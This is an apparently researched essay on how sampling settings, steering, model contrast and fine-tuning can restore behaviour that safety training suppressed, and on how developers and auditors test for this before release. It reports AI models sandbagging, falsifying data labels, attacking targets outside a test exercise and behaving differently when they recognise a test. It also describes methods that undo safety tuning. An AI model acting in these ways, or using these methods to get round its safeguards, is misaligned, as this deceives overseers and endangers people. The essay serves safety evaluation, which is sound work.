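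If the tasks are independent, the second result gives an upper limit of about 1 in 18,000 for the rate of such flags. The limit for the behavior itself is higher if the monitor misses some cases, and doubles to about 1 in 9,000 if it catches only half. Anthropic also reports that its monitoring of another model, Mythos 5.1, found no sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Calculating an upper limit from that result would require the number of completions monitored and the share of real cases that the monitoring catches.

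Counting failures is sometimes enough to compare two rates, even when one count is zero. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, but in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. The upper limit for the second rate is 0.015%, less than a tenth of the 0.17% in the first, so the explanation clearly made a difference. ALE and similar methods are more useful when both versions show no failures and a developer needs to know whether the new one is safer. They could show, for example, that training had reduced a failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, or that it had no effect.

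Such estimates are not yet practical for agents like GPT-6 Astra. A single run can be thousands of tokens long, and an importance-sampling weight is a product over all of them. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. Yang and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty, and ALE's evidence comes from answers mostly under 100 tokens.

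Even an accurate estimate applies only to the prompts it covers. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without trying to get around the model's refusals and found that the estimated rate could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5 7B, the estimate rose from zero to 14%. The GPT-6 Astra card reports a less extreme example from the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated cybersecurity challenges. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

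One way to deal with this is to estimate rates for many prompts and forecast the worst rate among new ones. Angell and colleagues did this successfully with 7,725 reworded requests, but they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the test set and the set they were predicting. This makes the forecast easier than it would be for new requests. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) studied a related forecast that extrapolates from the highest failure scores in a test set. They found that the forecast is usually too high, which is the safer error, but that this is offset when the test set misses a rare type of failure that occurs in deployment.

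OpenAI similarly warns that its own zeros don't establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings. The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. ALE would measure the failure rate on those tests more precisely, but it would not correct for any difference in behavior caused by the model recognizing a test.

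## What this means for releasing model weights

A company that hosts a model decides which settings its customers can change. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone who downloads them can use any temperature, draw any number of samples, contrast the model with another one or steer its activations. A failure rate the developer measured at the recommended settings then covers only one of the many ways people will run the model.

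A developer can't withdraw model weights after releasing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible for this reason, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that people can copy, modify and redistribute a model without its developer seeing it. A release therefore also exposes the model to methods that don't exist yet. When Goodfire introduced logit-difference amplification in August 2025, anyone could apply it to the Llama 3.2 models that Meta had released the year before.

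### Publishing a base model with its tuned version

Developers often publish a base model together with the version they tuned for safety. Anyone who has both can compute the difference between them, which is what amplification needs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Emulated Disalignment* that this difference can be used to reverse safety tuning without any training, and that the resulting output is more harmful than the base model's.

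The base model has no safety tuning, so publishing the tuned model alongside it adds only the risk beyond what the base model already poses. A developer can withhold both the base model and the difference between the two models by publishing only the tuned one. This isn't possible if an earlier version is already public, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where a model retrained without certain articles made it easier to extract those articles from its predecessor. Withholding the base model also makes it harder for outsiders to run audits by amplification, though a developer could give auditors private access to it.

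### Whether settings add much to fine-tuning

Anyone who can steer a model's activations can also fine-tune the model, often cheaply. If fine-tuning brings back all the behavior that changing a setting would, the settings add almost nothing to the risk of releasing the weights. The usual reply is that changing a setting requires no training data or training run, and that it can make a model less safe even when the user means no harm.

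In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried both routes on the same 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, all of which had gone through unlearning of hazardous biology. Fine-tuning was especially effective, restoring more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on a biology benchmark for every unlearning method that had left the model useful. According to the paper, this took 16 training steps or fewer. Its appendix lists some runs of up to 50, which is still very little training.

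The researchers found the changes to activations by optimization, using 64 benchmark questions and about 600 forward and backward passes through the network. Fine-tuning took a few dozen passes at most, so in this comparison the inference-time method needed data and more computation than fine-tuning. The claim that inference-time settings need neither holds better for temperature, random vectors and the contrast between two published models.

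In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for refusals in 21 open models. They tried 40 configurations of each method on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, models fine-tuned on harmful data averaged about 0.8. Changing the input's vector representation at inference time had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

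Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) provide the best evidence for the reply in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They found that changing activations restored deliberately hidden abilities about as well as fine-tuning did in eleven models, but failed on models with a stronger kind of suppression.

On balance, the comparisons support the objection for a determined person with suitable data. Even people without data or skill may not need to change a setting. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public, so others can use a model that one person has fine-tuned.

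Deployers can cause harm by accident through either inference-time settings or fine-tuning. Steering a model toward a data format can weaken its refusals, and Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also makes models more harmful. But a deployer who fine-tunes a model knows it has changed and may test it again, while one who raises the temperature may keep relying on the developer's safety results.

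The objection is weakest when a developer has made fine-tuning difficult. Changing an inference-time setting could then be the easiest remaining way to bring back the suppressed behavior, so methods meant to make suppression last need to be tested against both fine-tuning and changed settings.

### Filtering knowledge out before training

In the best-known attempt, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that might teach knowledge related to biological threats. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was between 8% and 10% of the documents. A weaker version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to put harmless documents back. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

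The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests, and they resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. Earlier methods had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on a forbidden subject.

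O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. Theirs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, since the benchmark they used and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, an inference-time setting that needs no training data matters more for a filtered model than for an unlearned one.

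The researchers did test one kind of changed setting, by optimizing changes to the models' activations. The changes were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others. The researchers suspect that the changes taught the models to exploit the multiple-choice format, which is plausible because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark. The filtered models could also use biological information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking reduced this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

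O'Brien and colleagues did not vary sampling settings or contrast the outputs of two models. Changing the sampling settings seems unlikely to recover facts that a model never learned, apart from lucky guesses, but contrasting its outputs with those of an unfiltered version could supply them. The researchers published their unfiltered version for research, which is reasonable for models this weak. Doing the same with a much more capable model would defeat the purpose of filtering.

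Filtering also seems better suited to removing knowledge than to preventing behavior. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made safety-tuned models less robust. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be toxic or try to help with a harmful request without knowing any particular fact. Filtering therefore can't replace the safety tuning behind refusals, which steering can weaken.

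### Later tests of filtering

Two later studies of medical knowledge support filtering over unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), teaching medical knowledge to 1.8-billion-parameter models took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after individual medical tokens were filtered out as after the unlearning method RMU. Filtering out whole documents took only 1.5 times as many as RMU.

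Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical knowledge and also suppressed it throughout training. They found that the benefit of adding suppression grew with model size. Recovering the knowledge took 3 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone for their smallest model, and 20 times as much for their largest. On medical questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest runs. They tested resistance only with fine-tuning.

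Their largest model needed about 2 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million, but the two numbers aren't comparable. The first is for predicting medical text, and the second is for answering questions about biology. A model can get better at predicting medical text partly by learning its style, which doesn't help much with answering biology questions.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenge the original result more directly. Attention layers multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys. If someone doubles the weights that produce the queries and halves those that produce the keys, the products and the model's outputs stay the same. But fine-tuning now changes the weights at different speeds, so the model may learn faster or slower.

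They applied this kind of rescaling to O'Brien and colleagues' models and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions for 293 steps. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5 | 42.7 |

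Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered models' resistance was an artifact of how their weights were scaled. The scores on training questions are consistent with this, but a model can raise those scores by memorizing answers. On new questions, rescaling closed only about 60% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, and scores varied by several points between runs. The experiment also ran for far fewer steps than the original 10,000.

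The last row is more troubling for filtering studies because that model's training data still included the biology documents, yet the model appeared at least as resistant as the filtered one. Slow recovery under fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is absent. Rosati and colleagues also prove that no measure of how much information a released model contains can by itself guarantee slow recovery.

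Rescaling leaves the outputs and the activations passed between layers unchanged, so it can't change what a higher temperature, a contrast or an ordinary steering vector brings back. Tests with those settings would be a useful check on the fine-tuning results, but Rosati and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Another approach, tamper attack resistance (TAR), trains a finished model further, simulating fine-tuning and adjusting the weights so that the suppression survives it. In Che and colleagues' tests, only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised a TAR model's biology score by more than 10 percentage points. But this resistance has little practical value because the model can barely hold a conversation. It scored 0.12 for conversation on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

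Hossain and colleagues found the same problem in a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with TAR to keep refusing. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its accuracy on the general knowledge test was about 18% instead of 45%. They also themselves applied seven defenses, including TAR, to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

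Both studies included inference-time changes to activations or to the vectors that represent the input. Neither tested different sampling settings or a contrast between two models.

### How developers test models before release

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

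OpenAI tested whether either version would reach the level it calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Both versions generally scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model did not reach High.

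OpenAI also considered marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what people can already do. On most biology tests, another open model already matched or came close to gpt-oss-120b's score. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those other models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss-120b added. They also warn that a series of releases could each add little and still make the overall risk high.

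The researchers varied some inference-time settings but always ran the model at its highest reasoning effort. Taking the most common of several answers didn't improve its biology scores. Repeated attempts helped more with hacking, but the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges would take 367 attempts at each. They report no tests of temperature, steering or a contrast with another model. The fine-tuning was so intensive that it may well have brought out any dangerous abilities those settings would reveal. But a well-meaning deployer can't learn from these results how reliably the released model refuses at other settings.

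Even this much testing was unusual. Che and colleagues note that Meta's accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no attempts to modify the models. Two publications from 2026 recommend more testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case tests before release that include deliberate harmful fine-tuning. It also describes data filtering as the safeguard currently hardest to remove, though it was published two months before Rosati and colleagues' challenge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers should test the model's safeguards against everything a user could do to them. Its list includes steering and merging models but not sampling settings.

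Public safety comparisons often leave sampling settings fixed as well. Li, Zhen and colleagues (January 2026) compared 32 open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, running each only at its default temperature, top-p and top-k. They chose the defaults because most users keep them and because these settings usually give the best performance. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether the models would rank the same at a higher temperature.

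### What a release evaluation would vary, and what it would cost

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer would need to test sampling first, including high temperatures, a top-p of 1 and repeated draws. The developer would also contrast the model with any related version that is public or soon will be, and test both random steering vectors and ones that deployers are likely to use. Image models would need testing at a range of guidance scales. The developer would then repeat the most revealing tests on a fine-tuned version, because a combination of changes can bring back suppressed behavior even when each change alone does not.

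Each test also needs a check that the model still works. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, the most harmful version of one model scored 18% on the general knowledge test, down from 59%. It complied with harmful requests, but its answers may not have been much practical help.

A rough calculation suggests that the inference-time tests are affordable:

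| Test | Design | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1,000 prompts, 15 combinations of temperature and top-p, 10 draws each | 150,000 |
| Contrast | 1,000 prompts, 5 strengths, 10 draws each | 50,000, each needing two models |
| Steering | 100 prompts, 1,000 vectors | 100,000 |

The sampling test is about as large as the January comparison, which made 4.6 million calls, or about 144,000 per open model. If answers average 500 tokens, all three tests together take about as much computation as generating 175 million tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so the tests need roughly a fifth of the arithmetic in one of O'Brien and colleagues' 300-million-token fine-tuning runs on a model of the same size. Generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training, and a second model has to judge the answers, so the tests would need more computing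 time than this estimate suggests.

Fine-tuning tests would still cost much more. Trying 40 configurations of each of nine methods, as Hossain and colleagues did, takes 360 trials per model. A developer with a limited budget could run the sampling tests on every release and save the larger contrast and steering tests for models protected by filtering or tamper-resistant training, where fine-tuning may not be the easier way to bring back suppressed behavior.

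## Which settings hosted models expose

Customers use a hosted model through an application programming interface (API) and can change only the settings the API accepts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have withdrawn settings that the experiments above relied on from many of their newest models. The main setting customers can still change is reasoning effort, which determines how much the model reasons before it answers.

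### What callers can set now

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests, as with Fable 5.1. For people who use Fable 5.1 through Amazon, AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1* says that temperature must be 1.0 or absent, top-p must be 0.99 or absent, and a request can't include both. Fable 5.2 always reasons, at one of five effort levels. Its API returns an error if the caller tries to turn reasoning off or force the use of a tool. It also rejects prefilled answers, in which the caller writes the opening for the model to continue.

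OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and token probabilities from any request with reasoning on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so their callers can't use these settings. Callers of GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can use them by turning reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, rejects requests to turn reasoning off, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). If OpenAI kept the GPT-6 rule, callers can't change that model's temperature either.

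Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept temperature, top-p and top-k but ignore them, according to the developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide. The sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still sets all three. Google lets developers control reasoning through the thinking level, which Basu Mallick and Schmid announced in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (2025). Gemini 4 may follow different rules from these smaller models.

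| Setting | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | Fixed | Fixed | Adjustable with reasoning off | Accepted but ignored |
| Token probabilities | Not offered | Not offered | Available with reasoning off | Fields exist in Gemini's general request format |
| Reasoning | Always on, five effort levels | Always on, adjustable effort | Off, or one of five effort levels | Adjustable thinking level |

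The entry for Gemini's token probabilities comes from HexDocs' *Gemini.Types.GenerationConfig*, which describes a program for sending requests to Gemini. A particular model may not use a field that the request format includes, as the temperature field shows.

### How the range narrowed

The first limits were on token probabilities and logit bias, a number that the caller adds to a token's logit to make that token more or less likely. In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that callers could use the two together to recover part of a commercial model's weights. A model computes its logits by multiplying its last activation vector by a matrix. If the vector has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, all 100,000 logits depend on those 2,000 numbers. Someone who collects enough complete sets of logits can therefore work out the vector's length and, up to a change of coordinates,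 the matrix.

OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but logit bias could move any token into that group. Researchers used this to recover the whole output projection matrix of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make such copying harder. The changes also affected work on suppressed behavior, because anyone who could reconstruct all the probabilities could have contrasted those of two hosted models.

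Companies gave users less control over temperature as they moved to reasoning models. A reference to OpenAI's API by the developer mixaill76 lists temperature and top-p as fixed at 1 on reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2, possibly except GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. It also lists logit bias and token probabilities as unsupported. GPT-5.4 accepts temperature, top-p and token probabilities only with reasoning off. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra launched in September without any of the three.

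Anthropic stopped accepting prefilled answers with Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 began rejecting any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default. A new version of Anthropic's API, dated October 21, rejects requests that contain these fields even at their default values, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026). Developers can stay on the older version, but they can change these settings only on models that still accept other values.

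The companies say little about why they removed these settings. Anthropic recommends using prompts to guide its models and notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical answers. This is useful to people who have to change their code, but it doesn't explain the removal. OpenAI's guide and changelog list the unsupported parameters without an explanation. Anthropic does say that it added an extra effort level in Opus 4.7 to give finer control over the balance between reasoning and speed. None of this is evidence that the removals were safety measures, although they do affect which suppressed behaviors a caller can bring back.

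### What the restrictions prevent

When a host fixes the temperature, callers can't raise it to make rare answers more likely, but they can still sample as many answers as they can pay for. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, including reasoning. If answers average 1,000 tokens, it costs about $120 to sample 3,000 answers, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 answers. For a behavior that occurs once in 100,000, the same chance takes 300,000 answers and costs about $12,000. Unlike a publisher of weights, a host can see these requests. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5.2, so someone who sends the same prompt 300,000 times leaves a record.

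A fixed top-p slightly below 1 eliminates some rare behaviors and leaves others about as common as before. The AWS page suggests that Fable 5.1 uses 0.99 when the caller omits the field. If so, the program can pick a token only if that token and all less likely ones have a combined probability above 1%. This rules out the 0.1% token in the earlier two-token example. But a behavior that requires three tokens in a row, each with a probability of 5%, would still appear about once in 8,000 answers, because each token would always pass the cutoff.

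Without token probabilities, callers can't amplify the difference between two models, or between two prompts given to the same model. They can still sample many answers from each model or prompt and compare how often particular words appear. This is much weaker because it can't detect a token too rare to show up in either sample.

Hosts that reject prefilled answers block the most direct way to skip an answer's opening, where Bach and colleagues found that safety tuning has the most effect. Callers can still request structured outputs, which follow a fixed format such as JSON. Anthropic recommends them as one replacement for prefilling. Xiong and colleagues found that steering a model toward JSON weakened its refusals. Structured outputs work differently from that steering and may not have the same effect, but hosts should test refusals with them turned on.

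Anthropic and OpenAI document no parameter for adding a vector to a model's activations, though a host could offer one. For a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, but users couldn't adjust the feature themselves. That December, Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service for steering open Llama models. Anyone could already download and steer those models, so Ember made steering easier but didn't extend it to a closed model. On open weights, fine-tuning often works better than steering, but according to TrustList, GPT-6.2 Astra's callers can't fine-tune it either.

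### What developers lose

A fixed temperature also removes a protection, because developers can no longer lower the temperature to make a one-in-a-thousand failure rarer. Callers also can't use Howard and colleagues' method for preserving refusals, because it begins each answer with greedy decoding, though the host could still run it for everyone.

Jacey (2026), in *Gemini 3.6 Flash Migration*, warns that programs that set the temperature to 0 for stable output will keep running on Gemini 3.6 Flash without an error, even though the setting no longer does anything. Without an error, some developers may not realize that they have lost control of the temperature and need another solution.

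The rules also vary between models from the same company. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting when the request doesn't specify reasoning effort, but GPT-5.5 rejects it because its default effort is different.

### What auditors lose

Some experiments described earlier are no longer possible on the newest hosted models. For example, an outside researcher can't repeat Paeng's comparison of two temperatures on Fable 5.2.

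A provider that silently ignores a setting is a bigger danger for research than one that returns an error. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, says it ignores sampling parameters sent to Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's API rejects them. A researcher who tested refusals at five temperatures through OpenRouter would sample from the same distribution each time and might conclude that temperature has no effect on refusals. One precaution is to check first that answers vary less at a temperature of 0 than at 1. Requiring identical answers at 0 would be too strict, since Larsen found that rounding differences alone often change them.

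Token probabilities also greatly reduce the sampling an auditor needs. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often an answer begins with a particular token, and the true probability is 1%. Estimating this with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 sampled answers. An API that returned the token's probability could provide it in one request. The reduction is smaller for a reasoning model because the probability depends on the chain of thought, so the auditor would have to average over many chains.

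Auditors could never do much amplification or ALE on hosted models, because both methods need full token probabilities, so the recent removals mostly took away simpler measurements. The companies can still use every method on their own models. Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and earlier models before releasing Sonnet 4.5, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of the results.

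### Graded access

Companies could give approved auditors more settings than ordinary customers get. They already vary access to models by customer. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two tiers for approved cybersecurity defenders. Daybreak Blue covers general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red requires separate approval for models trained for tasks such as penetration testing. GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model, is available only to approved organizations for internal research. Anthropic reserves Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, for organizations it has verified.

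These programs control which models a customer can use, but don't necessarily provide more settings. Mythos 5.2 has the same restrictions on sampling and prefilled answers as Fable 5.2. Still, the programs show that companies can check who a customer is and what the work is for, which is most of the administration an auditor tier would need.

The simplest form of auditor access would let auditors change temperature and top-p. They could do much more with full token probabilities for the released model and an earlier version, but research from 2024 shows that these probabilities can also reveal part of a model's weights. A company might reasonably hesitate to share them even with an auditor it trusts, because the auditor's systems could be insecure.

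As a compromise, the company could run the contrast itself. The auditor would choose the prompts and the amplification strength, and the company would return the sampled text. For each answer, ALE also needs the score, for extrapolation, and the relative probability under each model whose failure rate the auditor wants to estimate. That is far less information than a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step. The auditor would have to trust that the company ran the calculation correctly, and the method would first have to work on long answers.

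The auditor could likewise request random steering vectors or vectors for named traits, and the company would apply them. Ordinary callers can't steer these models, so the auditor would learn little from such tests about what customers can do today. The tests would be more useful for finding out what training left in the model, or what might happen if someone stole the weights.

If an auditor needs a company's approval for access, and the company can withdraw it at any time, the auditor has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Terms that fix the length of access in advance and allow the auditor to publish would help.

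### Testing the range that callers can reach

A host has fewer combinations of settings to test than the publisher of an open model, because its callers can change fewer settings. Testing Fable 5.2 on 1,000 prompts, with ten draws per prompt at each of five effort levels, would produce 50,000 answers. If the answers average 2,000 tokens, an outsider would pay about $4,000 in output charges. GPT-6.1 Terra needs a larger test because callers who turn reasoning off can also change temperature and top-p. Testing fifteen combinations of those two settings would add 150,000 answers.

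Reasoning effort may greatly affect whether a model refuses, and testing only the default level would miss that effect. Chen and colleagues' small model complied with far more harmful requests when it reasoned first than when it didn't. Leading hosted models may behave differently, and more reasoning could just as well make them refuse more reliably. Either way, a refusal rate measured at high effort is weak evidence about the rate at low effort, and vice versa.

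Hosts also need to test the service as a whole, because the model a customer names may not be the one that answers. Fable 5.2 runs with safety classifiers that can decline a request, and developers can have the API automatically retry many declined requests on Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Requests that touch on suppressed behavior are probably more likely than others to be declined and retried, so testing Fable 5.2 alone could miss some of the answers that matter most.
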